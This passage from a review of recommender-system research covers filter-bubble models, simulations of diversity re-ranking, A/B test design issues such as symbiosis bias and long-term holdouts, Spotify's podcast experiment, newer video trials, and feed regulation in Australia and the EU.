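People may still narrow their consumption without a recommender. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, offer an explanation for a 2014 study by Nguyen and others, which found this pattern among film viewers who did not follow recommendations. In their model, people find out how much they like an item only by trying it, and in doing so they also learn something about similar items.

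In an example from Aridor and colleagues, a viewer expects every film to be worth 0, then watches one worth 0.5. The viewer now expects 0.25 from a close neighbour of that film and 0.125 from a more distant one, so they watch the neighbour next. They are also less certain about the distant film, which has a variance of 0.94 compared with 0.75 for the neighbour. A cautious viewer values each film at its expected worth minus half the variance times a risk-aversion factor. If that factor is above about 1.3, the viewer will choose the neighbour over the distant film even when the first film was worth −0.5.

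In this model, people learn from recommendations which distant items are good, so each person explores more widely. But everyone receives similar information, so people's choices converge. The study also found that more varied consumption did not always make users better off.

The zero case therefore weakens the claim that recommenders narrow individuals' choices, but does little to weaken the claim that they concentrate choices collectively. How much it weakens the first claim depends on whether real people choose as these models assume.

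### Simulated users who accept any variety

The re-ranking simulation by Holzleitner and colleagues depends even more on its choice model. The simulated users pick uniformly from 30 items, whether or not an item suits them. If a re-ranker fills ten of the 30 places with niche items, a third of all choices will go to them, and the next model will be trained on those choices as if they showed that people like niche items.

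*Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) describes several alternative choice rules, under which simulated users always take the top item, favour higher positions, or prefer or avoid items with a particular attribute. The table applies these rules to a list of 20 hits followed by 10 niche items.

| How users choose | Share of choices that go to niche items |
|---|---|
| Uniformly | 33% |
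| Favouring higher positions, with logarithmic decay | 23% |
| Preferring hits, each 2.7 times as likely as a niche item | 16% |
| Strongly preferring hits, each 7.4 times as likely | 6% |
| Always the top item | 0% |

Under the strong preference for hits, the log records less than a fifth as much evidence of interest in niche items as under uniform choice. A simulation that uses only uniform choice may therefore overstate how well diversification works. It may also understate the original problem, because uniform choice makes the loop milder. Being first on the list brings no extra clicks under that rule, and in the two-item shop the advantage of the top slot made the gap grow.

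Holzleitner and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore differences in how people choose. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024) varied the choice model in *It's Not You, It's Me*. They simulated music recommendation with re-rankers that promote female artists, who made up 22% of the artists in the data. One group of simulated listeners played all ten recommended artists, and a second played each with a probability of one half. A third worked down the list and could stop after any artist, and a fourth did the same but was 10% more likely to play men.

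Over five retraining rounds, women's exposure depended much more on the re-ranker than on the choice model. But the comparison favours the re-rankers, because a re-ranker changes the measured list directly, whereas listeners' choices can change it only through retraining, and overall exposure hardly changed during the five rounds. The simulated listeners also had no tastes beyond a slight preference for men, so they never turned down an artist who didn't suit them.

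Real listeners may be receptive to recommendations with more music by women. Ferraro and colleagues cite a Spotify field study by Epps-Darling and others, which found that when recommendations included more tracks by women, listeners also went on to play more tracks by women when choosing for themselves.

In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) give simulated users tastes by placing every item and every user's preference on a single scale of genre. An item's utility is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's preference. For a user at 0.2 on the scale, an item at 0.8 with a quality of 0.9 has a utility of 0.3. An item at 0.3 with a quality of only 0.5 has a utility of 0.4, so the user would choose it over the better item. Users have only rough estimates of quality and genre, which they improve using recommendations. New items arrive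 in every round.

In these simulations, recommendations based on past consumption drew users towards the same blockbusters and did not make each person's consumption much more varied. Recommending the most consumed items within each genre did make it more varied. Diversification can therefore work even when users are free to ignore the recommendations, perhaps because users learn from them which unfamiliar items are good. But this method also made users more alike, so it would suit a team worried about each user's consumption narrowing better than one worried about users consuming the same things.

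Retraining is even harder if people choose items partly because they are popular. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) models choices that depend on an item's quality, position and popularity, and shows that a system may then be unable to distinguish quality from popularity, even if it explores.

### When one line of code reverses the result

The conclusion can also depend on how researchers measure the outcome. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) spent months trying to reproduce a simulation by Chaney and colleagues, in which repeated retraining made similar users consume more of the same items than they would with an ideal recommender.

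Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user, using the recommender's estimates of users' tastes, which change with every retraining. Winecoff and colleagues at first assumed that the pairs were based on users' true tastes, which stay fixed. The two versions differ by one line of code among hundreds. With pairs based on true tastes, matrix factorisation and attribute matching made users less alike than the ideal recommender did, which reverses the original finding.

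Both definitions of similarity are reasonable. Pairing users by the recommender's estimates shows whether people the system treats as similar end up consuming the same things, while pairing them by their true tastes shows whether people who really are similar do. In the second case, low overlap may simply mean that the recommender has failed to find what both people like. The evidence that retraining makes people too alike therefore depends on which definition is used.

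Winecoff and colleagues also compared four well-known simulations of narrowing and found that each defined homogenisation differently. Some followed one user over time, while others compared pairs of users or whole groups. Readers can't tell whether differences between the simulations' conclusions come from the definitions, the simulated users or the recommenders.

### A checklist for judging a simulation

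These questions help to decide how much weight a simulation deserves:

1. What does it compare? A test of a remedy needs a run without the remedy. A claim that recommenders cause narrowing also needs a run without recommendations, and a claim about retraining needs one in which the model trains only once.
2. Does the result hold under other choice models? At least one should let users dislike the added items, and another should favour the top of the list. If the benefit disappears under either, it depends on how real users behave.
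3. Do the researchers measure consumption as well as exposure? A re-ranker that puts a niche item at the top of every list improves exposure by design, whether or not anyone wants the item.
4. Do they report both breadth and evenness, for individuals and for the whole catalogue? Using standard measures alongside any new ones makes it possible to compare studies.
5. How fast does the simulated world change? *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2021) lists how long users stay active, how often they consume and how likely they are to give feedback among the behaviours a model can specify. New items and the time between retraining rounds matter too. Barlacchi and colleagues named the frequency of retraining in 2025 as a likely influence that they had yet to study.
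6. Is the code public? Written descriptions of a simulation often leave out details that change the outcome, as the attempt to reproduce Chaney and colleagues' results showed.
7. Do the simulated users behave like real ones? Researchers can start a simulation from an old log and check whether it reproduces what people did next.

Barlacchi and colleagues could readily make the last check, because they already take the daily number of purchases from real records that also show what people bought. If real customers' consumption became less even about as fast as in the simulation, their model of independent choice would be more credible.

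Passing all seven checks would not prove that a method works on a real service. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) warns against drawing that conclusion from good simulation results, but notes that simulations can catch many problems before launch. For example, a re-ranker whose benefit disappears once simulated users can refuse its suggestions probably needs more work before anyone tests it on real people.

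## Testing on live users and monitoring after launch

A live experiment, or A/B test, randomly assigns users to the existing recommender or a new one and compares how the two groups behave. Real people can ignore a suggestion, get bored or leave, so the result doesn't depend on a researcher's model of how people choose, as it would in a simulation. But most A/B tests last only a few weeks, and the two recommenders often learn from the same data.

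### Fixing the measures in advance

The short-video tests by Li and colleagues show why a team should decide beforehand what would count as success. When the platform adjusted scores by category in the rough ranking, people saw more categories and spent slightly more time, but likes fell by 1.07% and comments by 1.30%. A team would launch this version if its main measure were time spent but drop it if the measure were likes, so a team that chose its measure after seeing the results could justify either decision.

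Using many measures also produces more chance findings. Li and colleagues tested six versions on eight measures, which gave 48 main results. Even if no version had any effect, two or three of the 48 would probably pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

A joint objective needs at least two primary measures, one for engagement or welfare and one for the kind of narrowing the team wants to reduce. A music service trying to reduce narrow listening might choose the share of users who say their time was well spent and the number of genres each person plays over eight weeks.

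The team also needs limits on harm. Suppose it will accept a fall in retention of at most 0.1%, and the test gives an estimated change of −0.05%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12% to +0.02%. The fall isn't statistically significant, but the true loss could exceed the limit, so this version fails. If the team rejected only versions that caused statistically significant harm, harmful versions would usually pass small tests, which seldom detect it.

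Average viewing time can rise even when some users watch less. If 90% of users watch 1% more and the other 10% watch 5% less, the average rises by 0.4%, assuming both groups watched equally before. At Pinterest, totals for the home feed improved while less active users were gradually leaving. The team should therefore list the groups it will examine, such as new users, light users and people with unusual tastes. With 20 groups, one will probably show a significant effect by chance, so a surprising result needs a second test on other users.

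### How long a test should run

People often react to a change because it is new, and the reaction then fades. Some also leave the service, and a later average over active users no longer includes them. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, consider a streaming service that adds an advertisement between streams. Clicks on advertisements rise at first, then return to normal as users learn to ignore them, while some users get annoyed and quit. The authors measure the total effect as

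ΔERLV = E[Σ m(t) S(t)] with the change − E[Σ m(t) S(t)] without it

where m(t) is a user's activity on day t, S(t) is 1 while the user remains on the service and 0 afterwards, and E is the average over users. ERLV stands for expected remaining lifetime value.

Suppose 100 users each watch ten videos a week on the old feed. On a new feed, they would each watch 11 in the first week and ten a week after that, but two users would leave at the end of each week. In week ten, each remaining user would watch as much as a user of the old feed, but over the ten weeks the new feed would produce 9,200 views and the old one 10,000.

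Simionato and colleagues added a simulated early boost and simulated user departures to 14 days of click records from 41,768 users. Over 100 simulations, the average effect was +0.32 in the first week and +0.02 in the long run among users who stayed, but the change in lifetime value was −0.70. Because the researchers built in both effects, the simulation shows that a test can show a gain while lifetime value falls, but not how often this happens.

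More varied recommendations could have the opposite pattern, with an early loss while people see unfamiliar items, then a gain once they find some they like. In Google's six-week exploration test, the difference in the number of topics people engaged with grew over time.

To estimate how users adapt, Simionato and colleagues let people enter the test on different days. On the last day of a two-week test, the researchers can compare users who have had the new version for two weeks with users who got it that day. A holiday or a major news story affects both groups, so the comparison largely removes its influence. They combine many such comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise ones, then fit a curve of the form γ + αe^(−βt) and take γ as the lasting effect. The method's confidence intervals were half as wide as those of one earlier method and about a third as wide as those of another.

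This method doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because new and experienced users get recommendations from the same version of the model on any given day. The curve is also extrapolated from two weeks of data, so it wouldn't reflect an interest in jazz that takes people three months to develop.

A long-term holdout provides more direct evidence. It is a small random group that keeps the old version for months after everyone else has switched. Spotify had such a group in 2019. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues report in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* that the company assigned every user to one of 10,000 buckets and kept some out of all experiments on the app's home screen. A holdout can reveal the combined effect of many launches whose individual effects were too small to measure well. If 20 launches each narrowed people's listening by 0.1% and the effects added up, the holdout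 would show a difference of about 2%.

### When both groups train the same model

Even a year-long test can miss the feedback loop if the two versions share their training data. In the shop with two equally appealing items, one group of shoppers sees the existing ranking, which gives item A 80 of every 100 views, and the other sees a version that divides views equally. With 100 views each, the first group clicks A 40 times and B 10 times, and the second clicks each item 25 times. If the shop pools these clicks and retrains both versions on them, both learn from data in which A has 65% of the clicks. A would have had 80% if the whole shop had kept the old ranking and 50% if it had adopted the new one, so the test doesn't show the long-term effect of either choice.

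Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this error symbiosis bias. They argue that a test should preserve the feedback loop within each recommender, since that is part of its effect, and remove the loop between the two. In their model, the outcome for user i is

Yᵢ = β + δM + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ γ

where β is the recommender's basic quality, M is the number of items it can recommend and δ is the benefit of each additional item. The last term is what the recommender learns from other users. The weight wᵢⱼ is larger when users i and j are more alike, and γ depends on which recommenders the two of them use.

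Suppose a new recommender explores more than the old one. Before any benefit from learning, each user would click on 9 items a week with the new recommender and 10 with the old one. But the new recommender collects more informative data, which would add 4 clicks if everyone used it, while the old one's data add only 2. Launching the new recommender would therefore raise weekly clicks per user from 12 to 13. The table shows what different tests would find if half the users got each recommender and each recommender could learn as well from the other's data as from its own.

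| Design | Clicks with the new version | Clicks with the old version | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (everyone gets the same version) | 13 | 12 | +1 |
| Shared training data | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| Separate training data | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Clusters, with 20% of learning from other clusters | 12.8 | 12.2 | +0.6 |

When the old and new recommenders share data, both gain 3 clicks from learning, but only the new one loses clicks by exploring. The test therefore rejects a change that would have helped.

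With separate data, each version learns only from its own users, so neither can free ride on the other's data. But each model now has half as much data, and the new one loses more because its data are more useful. Unequal groups make this worse. If 1% of users get the new version, it trains on 1% of the data while the other trains on 99%. One solution is to compare two small groups of equal size and leave everyone else out of the analysis.

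A clustered test groups similar users and gives each cluster one version of the recommender, so most of what a model learns comes from people using the same version. The results are less precise because people in a cluster tend to behave alike. For clusters of m users whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated effect grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 1,000 users per cluster and a correlation of 0.01, a test needs about 11 times as many users for the same precision.

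The fourth design also divides the catalogue, as Google's exploration study did, so that each group sees only its own half. In the model, this adds another error if one recommender depends more than the other on a large catalogue.

Brennan and colleagues tested these designs in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, adding ten items at each of 100 steps. They compared four recommenders in pairs: a random one, an ideal one that knew users' tastes, one based on similar items, and one based on similar users. When the recommenders shared data, the test sometimes overstated, by nearly a factor of ten, how often users accepted a recommender's suggestions.

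All three alternatives reduced the error at the main setting. Separate catalogues worked best and clusters worst, although clusters didn't add a new error in the opposite direction, as the other two designs could. The ranking changed with the simulation's settings, so a team would benefit from simulating its own service before choosing a design.

A test on a large recommender provides some evidence of the problem on a real service. The test boosted recently published content in a quarter of the traffic, with whole countries assigned to one version or the other. Countries without the boost also engaged more with new content if their users' tastes overlapped more with those of the boosted countries. Overlap made almost no difference among the boosted countries. This pattern would be expected if the shared model learned about new content in one place and applied it in another. However, the countries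 may have differed in other ways, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous.

### Spotify's podcast experiment

The best-documented field test of engagement and diversity is Spotify's podcast experiment, in which personalised recommendations made each person's listening less varied. Holtz and colleagues studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries from 18 April to 2 May 2019, none of whom had ever streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. All of them saw a row of ten podcast suggestions near the top of the home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using people's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

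Personalisation raised the number of people who streamed a podcast by 36% and the number of streams per user by 29%. The additional streams came from people who would not otherwise have listened. People who would have listened with or without personalisation streamed slightly less.

The result for individual diversity depends on which users the average includes. With personalisation, the entropy of podcast categories was 11.5% lower among people who streamed something, but 21% higher when averaged over all users. Personalisation also led to 36% more listeners, and because a person who streams nothing has an entropy of zero, the extra listeners raised the overall average by about a fifth (1.36 × 0.885 = 1.20). A team that reported only the average over all users would conclude that personalisation had broadened people's listening.

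Comparing only the listeners has a different weakness, because personalisation changed who listened. Holtz and colleagues therefore used age, gender and account age to predict who would have listened with or without personalisation, and estimated the effect on those people. The entropy of their listening fell by 11.3%, so the narrowing doesn't seem to come from a change in the audience, provided those three characteristics capture the relevant differences.

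Listeners also became less alike, as their mixes of categories moved further from the overall mix. Listening spread more evenly across podcasts, and the Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most-streamed fell from 0.692 to 0.642. This is less surprising given that the alternative was a list of popular podcasts. A comparison with a varied but unpersonalised list might have given a different result.

Holtz and colleagues contrast their findings with a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which a recommender reduced collective diversity and left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher. The two studies used different algorithms, products and measures. Personalisation therefore has no fixed effect on diversity, and a service can't assume that another company's result will apply to it.

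People with personalised suggestions also streamed 10% more podcasts from parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed, such as search and their own library. Among people who used those parts, the entropy of these streams was 3.3% lower for those with personalised suggestions. This suggests recommendations influence what people look for on their own.

After the experiment ended, the differences shrank quickly. Spotify removed the row of suggestions for a few weeks, then gave everyone the personalised version in late May. The first weeks are therefore reasonable evidence that two weeks of exposure didn't change habits for long. The later weeks are weaker evidence because both groups were getting the same version.

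The experiment also leaves out the feedback loop, in which a model is retrained on the streams that its recommendations produce. Spotify computed the suggestions from data collected beforehand and never updated them, and the row disappeared once a person had streamed or followed a podcast. The narrowing therefore came from a single set of recommendations, and retraining might have increased it.

### Newer trials of variety

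More recent systems try to widen what people see by analysing the content better. *NEXT* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Meta that analyses a video's images and sound to predict what a viewer might want next. For example, it links part one of a story to part two, and a riddle to its answer. The model prepares these links in advance, and the service inserts the next video once a viewer has reacted positively to the first.

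In a test lasting several weeks on a platform with about 100 million users, watch time rose by 0.53% and exposure to distinct videos by 0.51%. Liu and colleagues present the second figure as a sign of broader discovery, but the two rises are almost equal, so people may have seen more videos simply because they watched for longer. Distinct videos can also cover the same subject, as a video and its sequel do. Liu and colleagues warn that long chains of links between such videos could narrow what people see, and they propose mixing in more varied recommendations.

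Negative feedback, safety and speed did not worsen significantly in the test. Given the test's size, this is reassuring, but without the confidence intervals readers can't tell how large a harm the result rules out.

*WATCHLENS* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a much smaller test, run on software that researchers can use without access to a company's platform. Thirty students watched short videos for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The home feed always drew equally from five categories. Only the suggestions beside the playing video changed, coming either from the same category or from all five. Each student used one version for two days and the other for the next two, with half the students starting on each.

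| Median per student | Suggestions from all categories | Suggestions from the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each video page | 34.0 seconds | 44.8 seconds |
| Total watch time per session | 700 seconds | 1,079 seconds |
| Videos per session | 23 | 25 |

The similar suggestions raised watch time per session by 54%. Students went back to the home feed after 31% of videos with varied suggestions and 25% with similar ones, but they left the site at about the same rate. They may have wanted more of the same when they clicked on a video, and gone to the home feed when they wanted a change. If so, a service could lose less engagement by putting its variety in the home feed.

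The varied list was not based on people's tastes, so the test provides little evidence about variety that suits the viewer. Kim and Lee also did not measure satisfaction, and students who watched for longer may not have been better off.

The table compares the field trials.

| Trial | What changed | What the researchers measured | Duration | Did the test isolate retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
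| Holtz and colleagues, Spotify | Personalised suggestions chosen to increase podcast listening | Consumption and concentration across podcasts | Two weeks, with follow-up | No, suggestions stayed fixed |
| Brennan and colleagues, large recommender | Boost for recent content | Consumption of recent content | Not stated | Partly, by dividing countries |
| Li and colleagues, short videos | Exploration, category adjustment or sliding windows | Exposure and some consumption | 3 to 13 days | No separate training data reported |
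| Liu and colleagues, Meta | Suggestions that follow on from the last video | Distinct videos shown and watch time | Several weeks | No separate training data reported |
| Kim and Lee, student test | Similar or varied suggestions | Watch time and movement between pages | Four days | No, the lists followed fixed rules |

Only the Spotify trial measured how attention was spread across the catalogue, and no trial measured diversity as two separately trained recommenders were repeatedly retrained. The tests at Pinterest and Kuaishou did neither. Google's exploration study, which used separate catalogues, came closer.

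Companies supplied the platform, the data or the authors for every trial in the table except the student test. Everyone who wrote *NEXT* works at Meta. Research involving companies can still be unflattering to them. For example, Spotify staff co-wrote a paper showing that the company's recommendations narrowed people's listening. But outsiders can't see the tests that companies chose not to publish.

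Selective publication also inflates published effects. Suppose a change truly raises engagement by 0.1%, and a test has a standard error of 0.1%. Only estimated gains above about 0.2% would be statistically significant, so if companies publish only those, every published figure is at least about twice the true effect. This matters here because many of the reported gains are a fraction of a percent.

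None of the five trials measured political viewpoints. Holtz and colleagues think their findings might extend to ideology, but their data included only categories such as comedy and sport. Experiments with YouTube recommendations in 2025 found that filter bubbles had limited short-term effects on opinions, but such experiments can't detect changes that build up over years. A recommender could also reduce the range of views people see without changing what they believe, so a small effect on opinions doesn't show that exposure stayed diverse.

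### Turning personalised ranking off

A service could instead show posts from the accounts people follow, newest first. This chronological feed doesn't use past engagement to select posts, although earlier recommendations may have influenced whom people follow.

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, argued against chronological feeds in September 2026. He told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). These are a company's claims about its own product, and "as much as 50%" is an upper figure that gives little information about the average user.

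Constantin objects that legislators see time on the platform as part of the harm, so a fall in engagement may be what they want. Hutchinson (2026) likewise suggests in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that less scrolling could benefit society even if it costs platforms money. The fall in engagement alone doesn't show whether users are better off, because they might be losing posts they value or escaping a habit they dislike.

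The claim about satisfaction is more important, if the evidence supports it. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, people wanted the posts chosen by the engagement-based ranking only slightly more than the newest posts. But participants were judging individual posts on a different service, and people may judge a whole feed differently.

Mosseri also argues, plausibly, that brands and publishers overwhelm a chronological feed. Suppose someone follows 20 friends who each post once a week and five brands that each post four times a day. Each week the friends produce 20 posts and the brands 140, so only one post in eight comes from a friend. Removing the ranking would end one source of concentration, but attention would still concentrate on the accounts that post most. Constantin replies that professional accounts learned to post so often because of ranked feeds. They might not stop,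 though, if the ranking disappeared.

Australia will soon provide more evidence. In September 2026 its government published a draft law that would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations (Prime Minister of Australia, *My Feed, My Way*, 2026). *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred a feed without such recommendations unless the user asked for them. The difference between the two approaches could be large, because people seldom use the controls that platforms already offer.

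Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports a maximum fine of 5% of a company's global revenue. The government has announced a 12-month transition, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026).

Comparing people who switch off recommendations with people who keep them will not show what the ranking does. Those who switch may already want to use the app less. During the transition, a platform could instead send the notification to a random half of users first. The effect on people who switch because of the notification is then

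(difference in the outcome between the two halves) / (difference in the share who switch)

If 30% of notified users and 5% of the others choose the chronological feed, and notified users spend two minutes a day less on average, then switching reduces time spent by an estimated 2 / 0.25 = 8 minutes a day for people who switched because of the notification. This assumes that the notification affects people only by leading them to switch. The same calculation would work for satisfaction or the number of different accounts a person reads.

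### What to watch after launch

A recommender that passes its test can still change as the catalogue, its users and its training data change. Suppose the Gini coefficient of consumption rises from 0.70 to 0.76 in the year after launch. If it rises from 0.70 to 0.75 in the long-term holdout, most of the increase probably has a cause other than the new recommender, such as a few very popular releases. If the holdout stays at 0.70, the new recommender is the more likely cause. The comparison is less reliable if the holdout's model trains on everyone's data, because the holdout will then drift with the other users.

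Services that re-rank for diversity should also record the list before re-ranking. If the Gini coefficient stays at 0.70 for the final lists but rises from 0.75 to 0.85 for the lists before re-ranking, the underlying model's recommendations are becoming more concentrated, and the final lists don't show it. Showing a small number of videos at random, as Kuaishou has done, provides another check. If the model predicts that 2% of people will finish a folk-music video, but 4% finish it when the system shows it at random, the model's predictions for folk music are too low.

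Creators may respond to a diversity objective by changing their labels. In 2019, podcast creators on Spotify chose their own category tags. 68% of podcasts had one tag, but some had as many as ten. Holtz and colleagues divided each stream equally among a podcast's tags, so a listener who played a single show with four tags had an entropy of ln 4 (1.39), the same as someone who played four shows equally, each with a different single tag.

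That was harmless as long as the tags didn't affect recommendations. If the recommender rewarded variety across tags, creators could gain exposure by adding more of them, and measured diversity would rise even though people heard the same things. But creators had a reason to tag honestly, because platforms such as the iTunes store could remove podcasts with inaccurate tags. A service can also track the average number of tags per item after launch and compare the results with a measure that creators don't control, such as similarity computed from transcripts.

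Monitoring should cover the same user groups as the test, along with creators. A new version can serve most listeners well but give less exposure to music in a minority language, and that loss may appear only after several retraining rounds. The team can decide in advance how large a loss to accept for each group and restore the old version if a loss exceeds that limit. For small groups, the team may need to combine several weeks of data to avoid reacting to random variation.

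Some of this monitoring is becoming a legal duty. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including those from their recommenders. These platforms must also explain the main factors behind their recommendations and offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that Australia's law requires annual written risk assessments and that platforms must identify major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms. The European law sets no minimum level of diversity, so platforms still have to decide which kinds of narrowing count as a risk and how to measure them.
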